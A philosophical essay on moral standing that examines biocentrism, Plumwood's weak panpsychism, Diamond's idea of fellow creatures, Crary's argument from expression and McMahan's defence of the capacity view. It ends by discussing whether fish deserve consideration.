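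In *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, the philosopher John Basl argues that the biocentrist's best hope is to explain an organism's welfare by its goals, and its goals by natural selection, but he concludes that this account makes biocentrism untenable. On this account, hawthorns have thorns because animals ate fewer of the ancestors that had them, so the thorns are for protection. If a disease leaves a hawthorn without thorns, something has gone wrong for the hawthorn, and we can say so without assuming that it minds.

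But a can opener has a similar history. Its blade is shaped as it is because earlier blades of that shape opened cans and people kept making them. If a history of selection gives the hawthorn goals, it seems to give the can opener goals too, and rust would then be bad for it. *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, presents this as a dilemma for biocentrists. If they reject the selection account, they have no way to give an oak a welfare, assuming Basl is right that no other account works. If they accept it, they must give moral standing to many things that Basl thinks nobody will want to include. He concludes that we should give up the ethic of life.

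A biocentrist could base an organism's good on self-maintenance instead of evolution. An oak repairs its bark and makes its own leaves. Can openers do nothing like this, so they would have no moral standing, though a machine that repaired itself and replaced its own parts presumably would. She could also accept that the can opener has standing and say, with Goodpaster, that it counts for next to nothing. I doubt that many would agree, because most people who feel uneasy about the oak feel nothing for the can opener, and they would take its standing as a sign that the theory had gone wrong.

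Basl's argument shows that having ends is not a sufficient reason to give plants moral standing, unless we are willing to give it to kitchen tools too. Plants could still have standing for some other reason.

### Consideration before proof

Goodpaster, like Singer, looked for a qualification and then asked which beings had it. The philosopher Anthony Weston rejects this procedure. In *Multi-Centrism* (2006), he describes the usual history of ethics as a circle that expands from the self to the family, all humans, animals and perhaps plants. He complains that its centre never changes. Animals get in because their suffering resembles ours, and plants get in because, like us, they are alive. He cites the philosopher Val Plumwood, who wrote that this kind of ethics "only extends and disguises" prejudice in favour of our own species.

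The complaint is only partly fair. I learned what hunger is from my own stomach, but a stranger's hunger matters because of what it is like for the stranger, not because it resembles mine. Singer can say the same about a pig's pain. Weston's point is stronger as a warning about evidence, since we may miss other kinds of minds if we look only for ones like ours.

His alternative draws on Thomas Birch (not the Birch of the crustacean review), who proposed what he called universal consideration in 1993. As Weston reports it, Birch argued that we cannot draw up or apply a test of moral standing without first paying attention to everything the test might cover. Birch also reversed the burden of proof, so that we should take other beings as valuable "until they are proved otherwise".

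The argument supports looking carefully at every kind of thing better than it supports presuming that each has value. A customs officer has to look at every suitcase but doesn't have to presume that each contains contraband, and a philosopher could likewise examine every kind of thing without presuming anything about its value. Birch needs a further reason for the presumption, and one possible reason is that the errors are unequal. If we wrongly give a stone some consideration, we lose a little time, but if we wrongly deny it to an animal, we may torment it for years. That seems a good reason for caution with animals. It gets weaker as the burden of consideration rises and the chance of wrongly denying it falls, and with stones that chance looks very small.

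Cheney and Weston (1999), in *Environmental Ethics as Environmental Etiquette*, contrast two ways of ordering knowledge and ethics. In an "epistemology-based ethics", we first find out what a being is like and then work out how to treat it. They say environmental philosophy inherited this order from mainstream ethics, mostly without noticing. In the "ethics-based epistemology" they recommend, how we treat a being comes first, because it affects what we can find out about it. They draw many of their examples from indigenous cultures. Weston later applied the idea to animals, saying that our ideas of what they can do will be inadequate until we give them "the space and time and occasion" to enter into a relationship with us.

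A frightened dog in a new home illustrates his point. For the first week the dog cowers behind the sofa, and a visitor might think it dull. It starts to play and follow people about only after someone has been patient with it. The owner was patient before she had evidence that the dog was lively, and she wouldn't have got that evidence otherwise.

### How treating something as a thing can make it look like one

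Weston calls the opposite process "self-validating reduction". According to Plumwood's summary in *Intentional Recognition and Reductive Rationality* (1998), people who deny that something has any depth or promise tend to treat it in ways that impoverish it, then point to its poor condition to justify the denial.

A farmer who thinks of pigs as machines for turning feed into meat might keep a sow in a bare stall where she cannot turn round. With nothing to root in or explore, she chews the bars for hours. A visitor who looks in to judge how much of a mind a pig has sees an animal repeating one pointless movement. The farmer can then say sincerely that he has kept pigs for thirty years and seen little sign of a mind in them.

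The same thing has happened to people. Men who kept women out of universities used to cite women's lack of learning as a reason. Plumwood uses the history of racism and sexism as proof that what observers expect of others affects what they can see in them.

The example of the sow is persuasive because we can check it. If someone gives her straw, space and company, she roots, builds a nest and takes an interest in the other pigs. The farmer's evidence was poor because it came from a sow in a stall. A supporter of the capacity view can accept this and agree that stalls are the wrong place to learn what pigs can do. On that view, the sow already had whatever capacities she has, and the standing that goes with them, while she was chewing the bars.

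Generous expectations can also mislead. In the early 1900s a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, spent years teaching arithmetic to his horse Hans, who seemed to tap out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number. Von Osten's patience brought out a remarkable ability that a colder owner would never have seen, but he mistook it for arithmetic, and only a sceptical test could reveal the mistake.

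### Andrews's case against Plumwood

In a 1998 exchange in the journal *Environmental Values*, Plumwood had to say how far she took this position. The exchange concerned "weak panpsychism", the thesis of her book *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993) that mind-like qualities are widespread in nature and don't belong to humans alone. She based it on intentionality, the philosophers' word for being directed at or about something, as a fear of dogs is about dogs. Plumwood extended the idea to goal-directed processes that involve no consciousness, so that it applied to plants and, more loosely, even to mountains.

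Andrews (1998), in *Weak Panpsychism and Environmental Ethics*, took Plumwood to be using intentionality to justify equal respect for all natural things. Plumwood had written that kinds of intentionality differ without forming a scale that has humans at the top. Andrews replied that scales are easy to find. We can count a being's intentional capacities or compare how complex a single capacity is. An acorn's only goal is to become an oak, while a person chooses between goals and sometimes has to settle a conflict among them. We can also compare how well beings integrate their capacities into one life. Someone who believes in a moral hierarchy could agree with Plumwood that mind-like qualities exist throughout nature and still use any of these scales to rank beings.

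He thought she faced a general dilemma. If humans and mountains have enough in common for both to be intentional, we can compare them in that respect. If they differ so radically that we can't compare them, it is implausible to call both intentional. The second half of this dilemma is stronger than the first, because two things can share a feature without it giving us any reason to rank them. For example, chess and football are both games, and we can compare them by the number of players, but that doesn't tell us which is the better game.

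Andrews also objected that Plumwood's criterion would admit machines. He observed that if we had to slash either Picasso's *Guernica* or a human being, we would know which to spare, and said the same of any machine, however sophisticated. But this shows only that a machine counts for less than a person, not that it has no standing.

His android example is more telling. In the second *Alien* film an android is torn in half. Andrews says we are horrified at first, but lose our moral interest once we see wires instead of blood and realise that the android isn't suffering and doesn't mind the damage. He infers that intentional capacities are not enough for moral standing and that a being has to be able to care about what happens to it. The example depends on our knowing that the android doesn't care, and we could not learn that from the wires alone. Andrews added, in 1998, that nobody had seriously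 argued for the liberation of computers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have since argued that a machine without any feeling could in principle be a person, so he could no longer rely on the absence of such arguments.

A further problem, Andrews suggested, is that a raw sensation of pain may not be about anything. Even if it is, he thought, it is bad because of how it feels. A being could then matter because it feels pain, whether or not that pain is directed at something. If he is right, intentionality is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral standing.

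He also denied that weak panpsychism tells us anything new. Plumwood had described mountains as products of a long natural process, with a direction and a potential for change. He replied that geologists already knew this, and that calling the process intentional only relabels it. He compared this to trying to win over a follower of Descartes who thinks chickens are automata by telling him that being an automaton is a kind of activity of the soul. The Cartesian would learn a new use of the word "soul" but nothing about chickens.

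Andrews argued for preserving mountains, partly on aesthetic grounds. He proposed that we see them *as if* they had intentions, much as we see irony or sincerity in a painting. His other reasons were the losses to humans and to conscious animals, and the thought that we let ourselves down when we quarry a mountain to build motorways.

### Plumwood's reply

Plumwood replied that Andrews had refuted a view Plumwood didn't hold. She had never proposed intentionality as the test of a being's worth, and she doubted that any single test could exist, even for humans. She claimed that we must be *prepared to recognise* intentionality in other beings if we want to communicate with them, adjust to them or negotiate with them. Someone who has decided in advance that an animal is a mechanism will not notice when it tries to tell him something. She was therefore asking less whether animals and plants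 are good enough for a rich ethical relationship than "whether WE are".

Plumwood did not really contest Andrews's main point, that weak panpsychism leaves room for moral hierarchy. She wrote that her view was compatible with some rankings and that nothing can stop "compulsive rankers" from ranking. For Andrews this defeats the theory, which he thinks was supposed to establish equality. Plumwood says she wanted to show that an alternative to the usual rankings is available and reasonable, and for that purpose it is enough that nobody is forced to rank.

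She did argue against ranking beings by the complexity of their minds. We don't think people deserve more respect for having thoughts about their thoughts, especially if those thoughts are about how to cheat somebody. She asked why more complex minds should make humans worth more than other species if they don't make some humans worth more than others. This works well against the idea that cleverer beings are better. It is less effective against an idea Andrews mentions in passing, that a being with more capacities may have a wider range of interests. Such a being could have more to lose by dying, even if it is no worthier.

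Plumwood recommended what she called non-ranking in place of equality. It makes little sense to rank yourself against a mountain, either above it or level with it. She noted that when hospitals are short of beds and doctors have to decide whom to treat first, we regard this as a regrettable necessity and leave it to committees that look at each case. A humane hospital tries to keep such choices rare. She thought we should treat other species the same way and avoid arrangements that force us to choose.

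On machines, she said that Andrews had overlooked a distinction from Aristotle. A bed's purpose belongs to the carpenter, while an oak's growth is its own. This distinction determines whom we should thank or blame. If a ticket machine swallows a passenger's money, the passenger should complain to the railway, not the machine. Some cases are mixed. A cherry tree in a garden grows towards its own flourishing but also serves the gardener's wish for fruit, and machines can develop "runaway" features that their makers never intended.

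The distinction may also answer Basl, since the can opener's purpose belongs to the people who make and use it, but only if a thing's origin decides whether its good is its own. The cherry tree casts some doubt on that, because growers have bred cherries for centuries and a tree altered by breeding still does badly in a drought.

Plumwood also denied that we merely project minds onto nature. She conceded that calling a mountain "brooding" reflects the observer's mood, because he may find it beckoning tomorrow when he feels better. But his mood has no bearing on whether he is right that the mountain is preparing to erupt. That difference is real, though it doesn't show that the mountain prepares anything the way a cook prepares a meal. We could give the same warning without mentioning an aim by saying that pressure is building under the mountain. Andrews's objection about relabelling therefore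 still seems to me correct here, but it has much less force with animals. If we say that a fox is trying to lead you away from her cubs, we predict what she will do if you turn back, and her behaviour would be very hard to follow if we left out her aim.

Plumwood scorned the proposal to treat nature only as if it had a mind. Dennett had recommended such a policy, which he called the intentional stance, for predicting what animals and machines will do. In *Nature in the Active Voice*, she later called it "doublethink", because its followers use the vocabulary of mind to make predictions but refuse to take the mind seriously in ethics. In the 1998 reply, she asked why those who believe in minds bear the burden of proof only when the minds are not human. We see somebody in a five-day-old baby without demanding proof, but we demand it for an adult pig.

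Comparing the pig with the baby shows that many people apply a double standard. The baby's brain and cries resemble ours, but so do a pig's brain and squeals, and a grown pig does much more than a newborn. This argument does not support the case for mountains, because they have none of the signs we rely on with babies.

Plumwood went further and wrote that nobody proves a stance, since "you choose to adopt it". She said that whether somebody is there in the pig is at least partly a matter of choosing a framework for ethical interaction. We certainly choose whether to approach a pig as a possible somebody, and the choice affects what we will notice. But if Plumwood means that our choice helps to settle whether the pig has experiences, she is surely mistaken. The pig's pain does not depend on our framework, just as a dog's pain did not depend on Descartes's opinion. For the most part she seems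 to hold the more modest view that our choice affects what we notice. This is a strong version of the claim that recognition comes first, in the epistemic sense described in the opening section.

### What is owed after attention

Weston offers some advice on what to do once we have paid attention without prejudice for as long as anyone could ask. He says we should "take care" with everything, waste no food, build neighbourhoods that are dark and quiet enough for animals to live in, and let representatives speak for other species when a decision affects them. In an emergency, he says, we should tread lightly, save what is left and avoid big risks. He adds that an ethic of this kind need not be a method for making decisions, and that it may sometimes be useful because it slows us down.

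As a practical example, Weston mentions that parks in the United States and Canada tell hikers who meet a bear to speak firmly, back away and not stare. Whoever wrote these instructions had watched bears closely and learned how to share a path with them. But a government couldn't use the instructions to decide whether it may build a road through the bears' valley. To object to the road, a representative of the bears would need some idea of what is good for bears and how much it matters.

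The position is vaguest about food. Weston allows that the suffering of animals is a point in favour of vegetarianism, but adds that in a Buddhist sense the whole universe "suffers" whatever we eat, so we need extraordinary care. I find this unhelpful. A pig that a slaughterman has failed to stun is not in the same condition as a sliced carrot, and a person who has attended carefully to both should be able to say how they differ.

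Plumwood gives rather more guidance. In *Nature in the Active Voice* she argues for an ethic of respect and attention "needing no stopping point", but she also says that we owe other species a share of the earth, and that we should look after the long-term well-being of whatever provides for us instead of giving it the minimum it needs to survive. This rules out treating an animal, or a river, as a slave, but it leaves many conflicts unsettled. If a farmer finds rats in his grain store, non-ranking implies that he should have built a store that rats couldn't get into, which is sound advice but too late to help him. Plumwood would want him to decide in context, and he will then probably ask how much the poison hurts and how badly his family needs the grain. Philosophers such as Singer and Taylor had already recommended asking these questions about suffering and need.

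This objection isn't fatal, because theories that offer rules also leave hard cases unsettled, and the farmer may have to use his judgement. But attention can only supply the facts on which he judges. To decide which of those facts count as reasons, he needs a view about what makes a life go badly.

### Can attention find nobody there?

Birch's presumption can in principle be corrected, since we are to treat things as valuable only until someone proves otherwise. Weston does not say in his account of it what would count as proof, and other parts of his view make it hard to imagine any. He describes other beings as always somewhat opaque to us, and says that how we approach them partly determines how they respond. If I sit beside a boulder for a month or even a year and nothing happens, a defender of the view can say that I approached it badly or gave up too soon. If silence can never count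 as evidence, an observer cannot discover that a thing has no inner life.

Weston might answer that he never claimed the boulder had an inner life. He thinks consciousness is only one way for a thing to be a "centre" with a character of its own, and that rocks and tectonic plates are centres in other ways. That makes his view more believable, but it also means a boulder would still have a place in ethics even if we were certain it felt nothing. He would then have to explain what could be bad for the boulder, and would face the same difficulty that Basl raised for biocentrists with the example of can openers.

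Plumwood leaves more room for a negative answer. She accepts that some descriptions of nature, such as the brooding mountain, are projections, and that the purposes we see in a bed are the carpenter's. A careful observer can therefore discover that an apparent mind was the observer's own mood or someone else's plan. But she gives no similar way to discover that an organism has no point of view, and she says she chose the idea of intentionality partly to avoid asking whether consciousness is simply on or off. Anyone who wants to know whether boiling hurts a crab has to ask that question.

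An observer who attends to a being can reach a negative result if she says beforehand what she expects to see. With the sow, she could predict that straw and company will change the animal's behaviour, and she would have to reconsider if they didn't. Pfungst did something like this with Hans. This would be harder with an oak. It responds to light, water and injury, but she would first have to decide which responses, if any, were signs of a point of view.

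Nobody can attend to everything with the patience a frightened dog requires. A person with one afternoon to divide between a caged hen and a gravel path will attend to the hen first. She does so because she already believes, from what she knows about birds and gravel, that the hen is far more likely to have a point of view.

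## Arguments that seeing a mind already involves an ethical attitude

Someone who visits a caged hen before a gravel path seems to act on a belief about hens. But the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that "belief" was the right word for how we relate to other people's minds. Later philosophers have used his work to argue against Singer and Regan's capacity view, which holds that we first find out what a creature can feel and then work out what we owe it. On their account, we could never have found out what it feels if we hadn't already taken it to matter.

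### Attitude and acknowledgement

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined saying of a man, "I believe that he is suffering", and asked whether he also believed that the man wasn't an automaton. The second belief sounds odd because people hardly ever wonder whether someone is an automaton. Wittgenstein wrote that his attitude towards the man was "an attitude towards a soul", and that he was not of the *opinion* that the man had a soul.

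Suppose a friend hits his thumb with a hammer. He yells, and you wince and go to look for ice. You may wonder whether he has broken the thumb, but you don't infer from the noise that he probably has a mind. You were already treating him as somebody before the accident. This attitude needn't be kind. People also envy, resent and deceive each other, and they don't try to deceive inanimate objects.

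The American philosopher Stanley Cavell brought this idea closer to ethics in his essay "Knowing and Acknowledging" (1969). A sceptic says that we can never know another person's pain because we can't feel it. Cavell replied that we want more from each other than knowledge, and he didn't try to provide the certainty the sceptic asks for. A man who arrives an hour late may know that he is late without acknowledging it. To acknowledge it, he has to do or show something, for example by apologising. Similarly, "I know you're in pain" is usually a response to someone's suffering and rarely a report on how sure the speaker is.

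For Cavell, a failure to know may be simple ignorance, but a failure to acknowledge is something more definite, such as callousness or exhaustion. A nurse who hears a patient groan and turns up the radio knows he is in pain and responds to him badly. A cook who accepts that crabs feel pain and shrugs is responding to them in much the same way.

This doesn't show that knowing other minds depends on an ethical attitude, since the nurse knows and still withholds sympathy. Cavell went further, suggesting that someone who never acknowledged another's pain in any way wouldn't know what it means for another to be in pain. Axel Honneth later drew on this idea in his theory of recognition.

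### Corpses, names and pets

In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, the American philosopher Cora Diamond (1978) used a similar way of thinking to criticise Singer's and Regan's arguments for vegetarianism. She was a vegetarian and had no doubt that animals feel pain. Singer and Regan asked which capacities make it wrong to kill people for food, and whether animals share them. Diamond objected that our dealings with people don't start from their capacities at all.

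Her first example is the dead. We don't eat people who have died in car accidents, even though their flesh might be good to eat, and we don't eat our own amputated limbs. A corpse can't suffer or be killed, so neither suffering nor a right to life explains our reluctance. Diamond argues that people's distress at the thought of being eaten after death doesn't explain it either, because that distress comes from what it is to eat a dead person. A follower of Singer has no objection to eating a cow killed by lightning. If he really thought that eating cows was on a par with eating people, he would have to object, or else dismiss our refusal to eat our dead as squeamishness.

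Another example is a child's name. Diamond thinks naming children is part of how we come to understand what kind of being a child is. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind calls a pupil "Girl number twenty". She loses something by this, but not in the way she would lose an inheritance she had a right to. On Diamond's reading, Gradgrind would like to live in a world where human beings have numbers because numbers are more efficient, and he hasn't first grasped what a child is and then broken a rule about how to treat one.

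We also name our pets, keep them in our houses, talk to them, and don't eat them. A pet rabbit may have exactly the same capacities as a rabbit in a butcher's yard, so capacities can't explain why we treat the two differently. According to Diamond, people who ate their pets wouldn't have pets in our sense of the word. *Fish as fellow creatures* (Winther and Myskja, 2023) describes a case from Norway. An 18-year-old posted a picture of a meal she had made from her horse, Drifting Speed, which had had an incurable disease. Strangers called her a murderer and sent death threats, and afterwards she could buy horses only under a false name. Her critics objected to her eating a pet, since they can't have thought that a dead horse minded.

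From examples like these, Diamond concludes that having duties to human beings is part of our idea of a human being, rather than something that follows from what human beings are. She says we learn the difference between people and animals partly at dinner, where "We are around the table and they are on it." She doesn't think the difference would disappear if biologists discovered that apes or dolphins are more like us than we thought, because people formed the idea of it while knowing how much they had in common with animals.

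The examples show that capacities don't explain everything about how we treat each other, but they are weaker evidence that our treatment is right. A visceral reaction to eating a horse may express an understanding of what pets are, but the people who sent the death threats presumably also felt that they understood this.

### Why "fellow creature" is not a biological term

Diamond still wants to speak on behalf of animals, and she does so using the idea of a fellow creature. She takes it from a poem by Walter de la Mare about a titmouse that feeds on a hanging nut and then flies off into "Time's enormous Nought". She describes a fellow creature as "a being in a certain boat", whose company we might also seek. She thinks calling a bird a fellow creature is no more a biological statement in poetic language than calling a person a traveller between life and death.

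Two people can therefore agree on all the biology and disagree about whether an animal is a fellow creature. A farmer who calls rats vermin can agree about their anatomy with his daughter, who keeps one as a pet. She responds to her rat in ways that people first learn with each other. Diamond mentions pity, charity (as when we feed birds in winter) and fairness (as when a hunter gives an animal a sporting chance). The farmer has withdrawn these responses from rats, though he may keep them for his horses.

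She uses the idea of withdrawal to answer an obvious objection. If children learn what animals are by seeing them eaten, then children in a slave society learn what slaves are by seeing them serve at table, so her account might seem to justify slavery. She asks us to imagine a hard-headed slaveholder whose neighbour frees his slaves on his deathbed. The slaveholder thinks this foolish but not mad, whereas he would think it mad if the neighbour had freed his cows. So he does recognise the slaves as human beings, but withholds part of what goes with that recognition. George Orwell experienced a similar tension in the Spanish Civil War. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", but he couldn't shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he saw him as a fellow creature.

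This is a good reply because it shows how people can criticise a practice from within, but it works only on people who already feel some fellowship with animals. Diamond admits that she has nothing to say to someone who feels none. She adds that an abstract principle of equality won't move him either, which is probably true. But Singer's principle also covers what we owe to animals that nobody pities, and Diamond has more trouble with those.

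Diamond's most surprising claim is that we can't simply point at something and say that, whatever else it is, it can suffer and so we ought not to make it suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this so clearly false that she couldn't have meant it. She stood by it, and said that such sentences get their force from the ideas of human being and animal that we read into them. Bennett seems to have the better case. If a diver finds an unknown creature in a net and somehow learns that it is in agony, she has a reason to cut it free before she knows what it is. Diamond could reply that the diver already thinks of it as an animal, but "animal" would then mean little more than "something that can suffer".

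Deininger's (2020) German study of the fellow-creature idea, *Mitgeschöpfe in Cora Diamonds Moralphilosophie*, makes Diamond's disagreement with Singer and Regan look narrower. He follows Susanna Monsó and Herwig Grimm, who point out that an individual's characteristics include its species as well as its abilities. On this reading, Diamond can accept that how we treat a being depends on its characteristics, and she objects only to theories that consider capacities or interests but treat being human as irrelevant.

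### Crary's argument from expression

The philosopher Alice Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, offers a general argument where Diamond mostly relies on cases. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a necessary connection between states of mind, such as pain, and ways of expressing them.
2. We understand these expressions as calling for certain responses.
3. To understand them in this way, we need some sense of what matters in the life of the creature.
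4. Having this sense is an ethical orientation, if we use "ethical" broadly.
5. So an ethical orientation towards a creature is a condition of ascribing states of mind to it, and not a result.

To support the connection between mind and expression, Crary asks us to imagine that a woman in the next office is in excruciating pain, yet breathes regularly, reads her book and makes no effort to hide anything. Crary doubts that we can make sense of this. If the woman feels no urge to cringe, cry out or protect part of her body, nothing about the sensation seems awful any more, and we can no longer recognise it as pain.

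A patient who wakes during an operation after a drug has paralysed her muscles may be in terrible pain without moving. This doesn't refute Crary, because the patient surely has the urge to cry out. But it means that the necessary connection is between pain and the urge, which other people may be unable to see, so a surgeon looking straight at the patient could fail to notice that she is in pain.

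Crary next considers how we understand expressions. She points out that children learn what pain is partly because adults respond when they cry, and partly because adults shape how the children respond to others. In the process, children learn the role that pain has in people's lives, along with words such as "groan" and "grimace", which differ from physical descriptions of a sound or a moving cheek. Someone who understands that a man is groaning, and not just making a low noise, already understands that some responses would be appropriate and others wouldn't. Crary's view therefore differs from behaviourism, which would reduce pain to physical movements.

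One could object that the way we learn a word needn't limit how we use it later. A laboratory technician can learn to score a mouse's pain by how far it has closed its eyes, and she may do this all day without feeling any concern. But she understands what she is scoring only because she knows what pain is like and why a creature would want it to stop. Crary's argument seems right on this point, which is a real objection to the idea that a neutral observer discovers pain first and learns only later that it is bad.

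Crary calls any sense of what matters in a life "ethical", so her conclusion is less demanding than it sounds. To understand a mouse's pain, the technician has to see that it matters to the mouse, but she doesn't have to see it as a reason for *her* to do anything. Even a torturer would have to see that pain matters to the victim in order to understand it.

Crary makes the same argument about animals. We can't make sense of the idea that a dog lying quietly at our feet is in excruciating pain, and we learn what a dog's pain is by learning to respond to it. Michael Leahy had used Wittgenstein to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that a dog can't consider how long its wounds will take to heal or whether someone will put it down, and so its pain has no real importance for it. Crary replies that children have the capacities on which language builds before they can talk, so a dog's lack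 of language doesn't show that it lacks them. Leahy has given us no reason to doubt that when a dog hit by a car shakes and whimpers, the pain is horrible for the dog.

### Cruelty and objectivity

Crary argues that even if recognising a mind requires an ethical orientation, we can recognise someone's mind and still treat her badly. She calls the opposite conclusion absurd. We may have the right orientation and still misunderstand a person or an animal. We may also understand them quite accurately, see how they deserve to be treated, and fail to act on it.

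The answer saves the argument from an obvious falsehood. But if an accurate view of someone's mind is compatible with cruelty, people who see the minds of animals more clearly may not treat them any better. Crary could reply that a cruel person with an accurate view at least sees what he is violating.

The other objection is that her view makes the mind subjective. Whether a man is in pain is a matter of fact, but whether his groans deserve sympathy seems to depend on how we feel about them. Crary replies that this objection assumes a particular idea of objectivity, that we can get an accurate view of the world only by setting aside everything that depends on our own responses. She argues that nobody clearly understands what such a view would be. Even in perception, what we see can support a belief only if we already grasp it through concepts that connect it with other things we have seen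 or might see, so a bare sensation with no contribution from us couldn't be a reason to believe anything.

Critics add that judgements about what deserves a response are circular, because we defend them with other judgements of the same kind. Crary thinks this circularity is harmless. If someone tells us that we find a death tragic only because of what else we value, we can examine those values and show that they aren't mere prejudice. We can still make mistakes, because we may be inattentive, misread a custom, or know too little about how animals of a certain kind live.

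This reply shows that an ethical attitude could reveal something real, but not when it does. Von Osten's patience with his horse, for example, misled him.

Crary extends her argument beyond sensitivity to pain. She thinks we are right to have this orientation towards all human beings and animals, including those that have lost the mental capacities typical of their kind. In her view, someone who can't see that a severely brain-damaged dog has suffered a pitiable loss is missing something, and so is someone who can't see why a driver would avoid running over a dead animal. She concludes that recognising a creature as an animal by itself gives us reasons to treat it in certain ways.

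### McMahan's reply to Mulhall and Diamond

Jeff McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, had already defended the capacity view against several of Wittgenstein's followers. He accepts that a relation such as parenthood gives parents special reasons to look after their child. But he holds that the basic reasons everyone has not to kill or harm a being come from what that being is like in itself.

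One of his targets is Stephen Mulhall, who wrote in 2002 that seeing someone as a human being means seeing a fellow creature whose body places her in a common life with language and culture. Mulhall included people with severe disabilities, on the grounds that they either share in this life or would do so but for "the shocks and ills to which all human flesh and blood is heir".

McMahan objects that people with the most severe cognitive impairments don't share our language or culture, and that some animals take a larger part in our lives than these people can. The philosopher George Pitcher and his partner loved their two dogs as surrogate children, and guide dogs lead their owners safely through human surroundings. If claims on us depend on sharing our life, these dogs may have stronger claims than some human beings. Mulhall can't answer this by saying that only misfortune keeps the impaired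 people from sharing our life. That would concede that someone can be a fellow creature without sharing in the common life, and he would have to explain why the reason for her exclusion matters so much. McMahan also doubts that being born with limited capacities is a misfortune for a human being if it isn't one for a dog.

He notices another awkward result. If fellowship comes in degrees and our claims on each other vary with it, we owe less to a distant people whose culture is strange to us. We owe them less still if they suffer from an inherited disease that we could never have had.

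McMahan rejects the suggestion that people with severe cognitive impairments share in our life simply because it is our practice to recognise them as fellow creatures. If the practice conferred their standing, he argues, that would make "whatever we collectively do automatically self-justifying". In the fairly recent past, most people with such impairments were left to neglect in dismal institutions. If practices confer standing, these people mattered less then than they do now, and hiding them away wronged them less than it would now. McMahan is surely right to call this plainly unacceptable.

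McMahan challenges Diamond to say what it means to have a human life to lead, if this isn't a matter of biology. In a later essay, Diamond had mentioned how touching it can be when a severely impaired person responds to music. McMahan answers that such a response is the kind of individual characteristic his view takes into account, and that we would find it moving in an animal too.

McMahan isn't persuaded by her example of corpses either. He wouldn't eat his own dog if it died naturally. But if a lunatic threatened to kill the dog unless he ate a piece of a human corpse, he would try to eat it, though with the utmost repugnance. If eating a small piece of corpse greatly lengthened people's lives, he suspects that most would soon lose their scruples. Herodotus tells of Greeks who burned their dead and Callatians who ate their dead fathers, and each group was horrified by the other's custom.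 Our own customs are not very consistent. We hold a funeral for a premature baby that dies a day after birth, but usually not for a fetus that was older and more developed when it died. McMahan asks which of the two, our customs or the capacity view, should make us doubt the other.

Finally, he argues that we aren't bound by inherited concepts. If our ancestors built a moral difference between people and animals into the idea of a human being, we can form better ideas. He concludes that "human being", without its biological meaning, is a "rhetorical ornament" used in these writings when no arguments are left.

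### Does the charge of self-justification hit all three?

This objection works against Mulhall only on a reading that McMahan offers as a possibility. Mulhall could reply that recognition does not confer standing, but he would then face again the problem that some dogs share more of our life than some people do.

Diamond is more vulnerable to this objection, because she says outright that what human beings are doesn't justify our having duties to them. But she doesn't think that every existing practice is acceptable. The slaveholder in her example fails to treat his slaves as what they in some sense are, and he half knows it. In a reply that Winther and Myskja quote, Craig Taylor adds that her view allows concepts to change, so we could come to think of pets differently or stop having them. This is true, but it answers only the complaint that we are stuck with our concepts. We might come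 to think of pigs as companions, or of dogs as food, and we would still want to know which change was an improvement.

Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, gives some support to Diamond and Mulhall. He argues that McMahan keeps treating "human being" as a purely biological term, when in ordinary use it means much more. Someone who argues against narrow nationalism is likely to say "But we are all human beings!", and she isn't referring to genetics. Grau also thinks that belonging to a kind can matter even to those who lack its typical abilities. On his view, a woman with a severe impairment has missed something that a dog with similar abilities has not. McMahan tests this idea by imagining that scientists give a chimpanzee the mind of a ten-year-old child, which it then loses. He thinks the chimpanzee is as unfortunate as a child who suffers the same loss. Grau proposes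 comparing an individual both with what it could have been and with what is normal for its kind. On his view, the child has then suffered two sorts of deprivation and the chimpanzee only one.

This seems a sensible compromise about misfortune. But as Grau himself says, judging that someone is deprived is different from judging her moral standing. We may feel sorrier for the woman than for the dog without concluding that it is worse to hurt her.

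McMahan's charge mostly doesn't apply to Crary, who wrote five years later. On her view, our orientation lets us see what is there rather than creating it, so a society that shut disabled people away was overlooking something about them, even if everybody in it agreed. She holds that we can't know about other minds without recognition, not that recognition constitutes standing.

A related worry does apply to Crary's view. She says that no neutral fact could justify the orientation, and that what it reveals shows we are right to have it. But prejudice can seem to confirm itself in the same way, as it did for the farmer who saw little sign of a mind in his penned sow. Crary would say that the farmer is inattentive, but a sow can't correct him as a person could, and a horse couldn't correct von Osten. With animals we therefore need some check that doesn't depend on already seeing them in the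 right way, such as the one Pfungst carried out.

Someone who holds the capacity view can accept all five steps. It might be that we need a certain attitude to see that a dog is in pain, and that the dog's claim on us still comes from the pain. Crary relies on the cases of the brain-damaged dog and the dead animal on the road to show that being an animal is enough by itself for moral standing. Many people will share her reactions to these cases, but McMahan can raise the same question here that he raised about funerals.

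### Fish

If we know minds through expression, fish should be a difficult case, and Winther and Myskja agree that they are. Fish have no facial expressions or cries that we can read. A salmon on a deck only opens and closes its mouth. Fish are also cold and slimy, they live out of sight, and Norwegian fish farmers often call them "biomass" and count their deaths in tonnes. Diamond's examples are mostly animals that people can communicate with in some way, and her metaphor of the boat doesn't suit fish either because, as Winther and Myskja point out, fish don't want to be in a boat.

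The researcher Clemens Driessen reportedly held workshops to find out why people disregard fish. He concluded that participants did so mainly because they found fish too different from themselves and couldn't imagine a meaningful relationship with one, rather than because they lacked information about whether fish can feel. This suggests that facts about capacities may not be enough to motivate people, but it doesn't show that those facts are irrelevant to what people ought to do.

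Winther and Myskja propose that we can learn to see fish as fellow creatures through what the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch called attention, "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Science can help with this. Someone who has read that salmon suffer when lice gnaw through their skin, and become stressed when a human shadow falls on the water, may look differently at a pen full of them. People who spend time with fish often already care about them. The journalist Dan Barry wrote that he saw, or thought he saw, panic in the tiny eyes of his daughter's dying fish.

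Barry was right to add "or thought he did", since a fish's eyes look much the same whatever happens to it. We know about the salmon and its lice because researchers studied the skin, behaviour and stress of fish. Their method is much closer to the inference from evidence that Singer recommends than to the direct perception that Crary describes. Winther and Myskja would answer that researchers couldn't interpret their results without already having some idea of what an animal's life is like. That is plausible, but the researchers needed only a general idea of pain and stress, which they could have learned from people and dogs. They could find out that lice hurt fish without first seeing fish as fellows.

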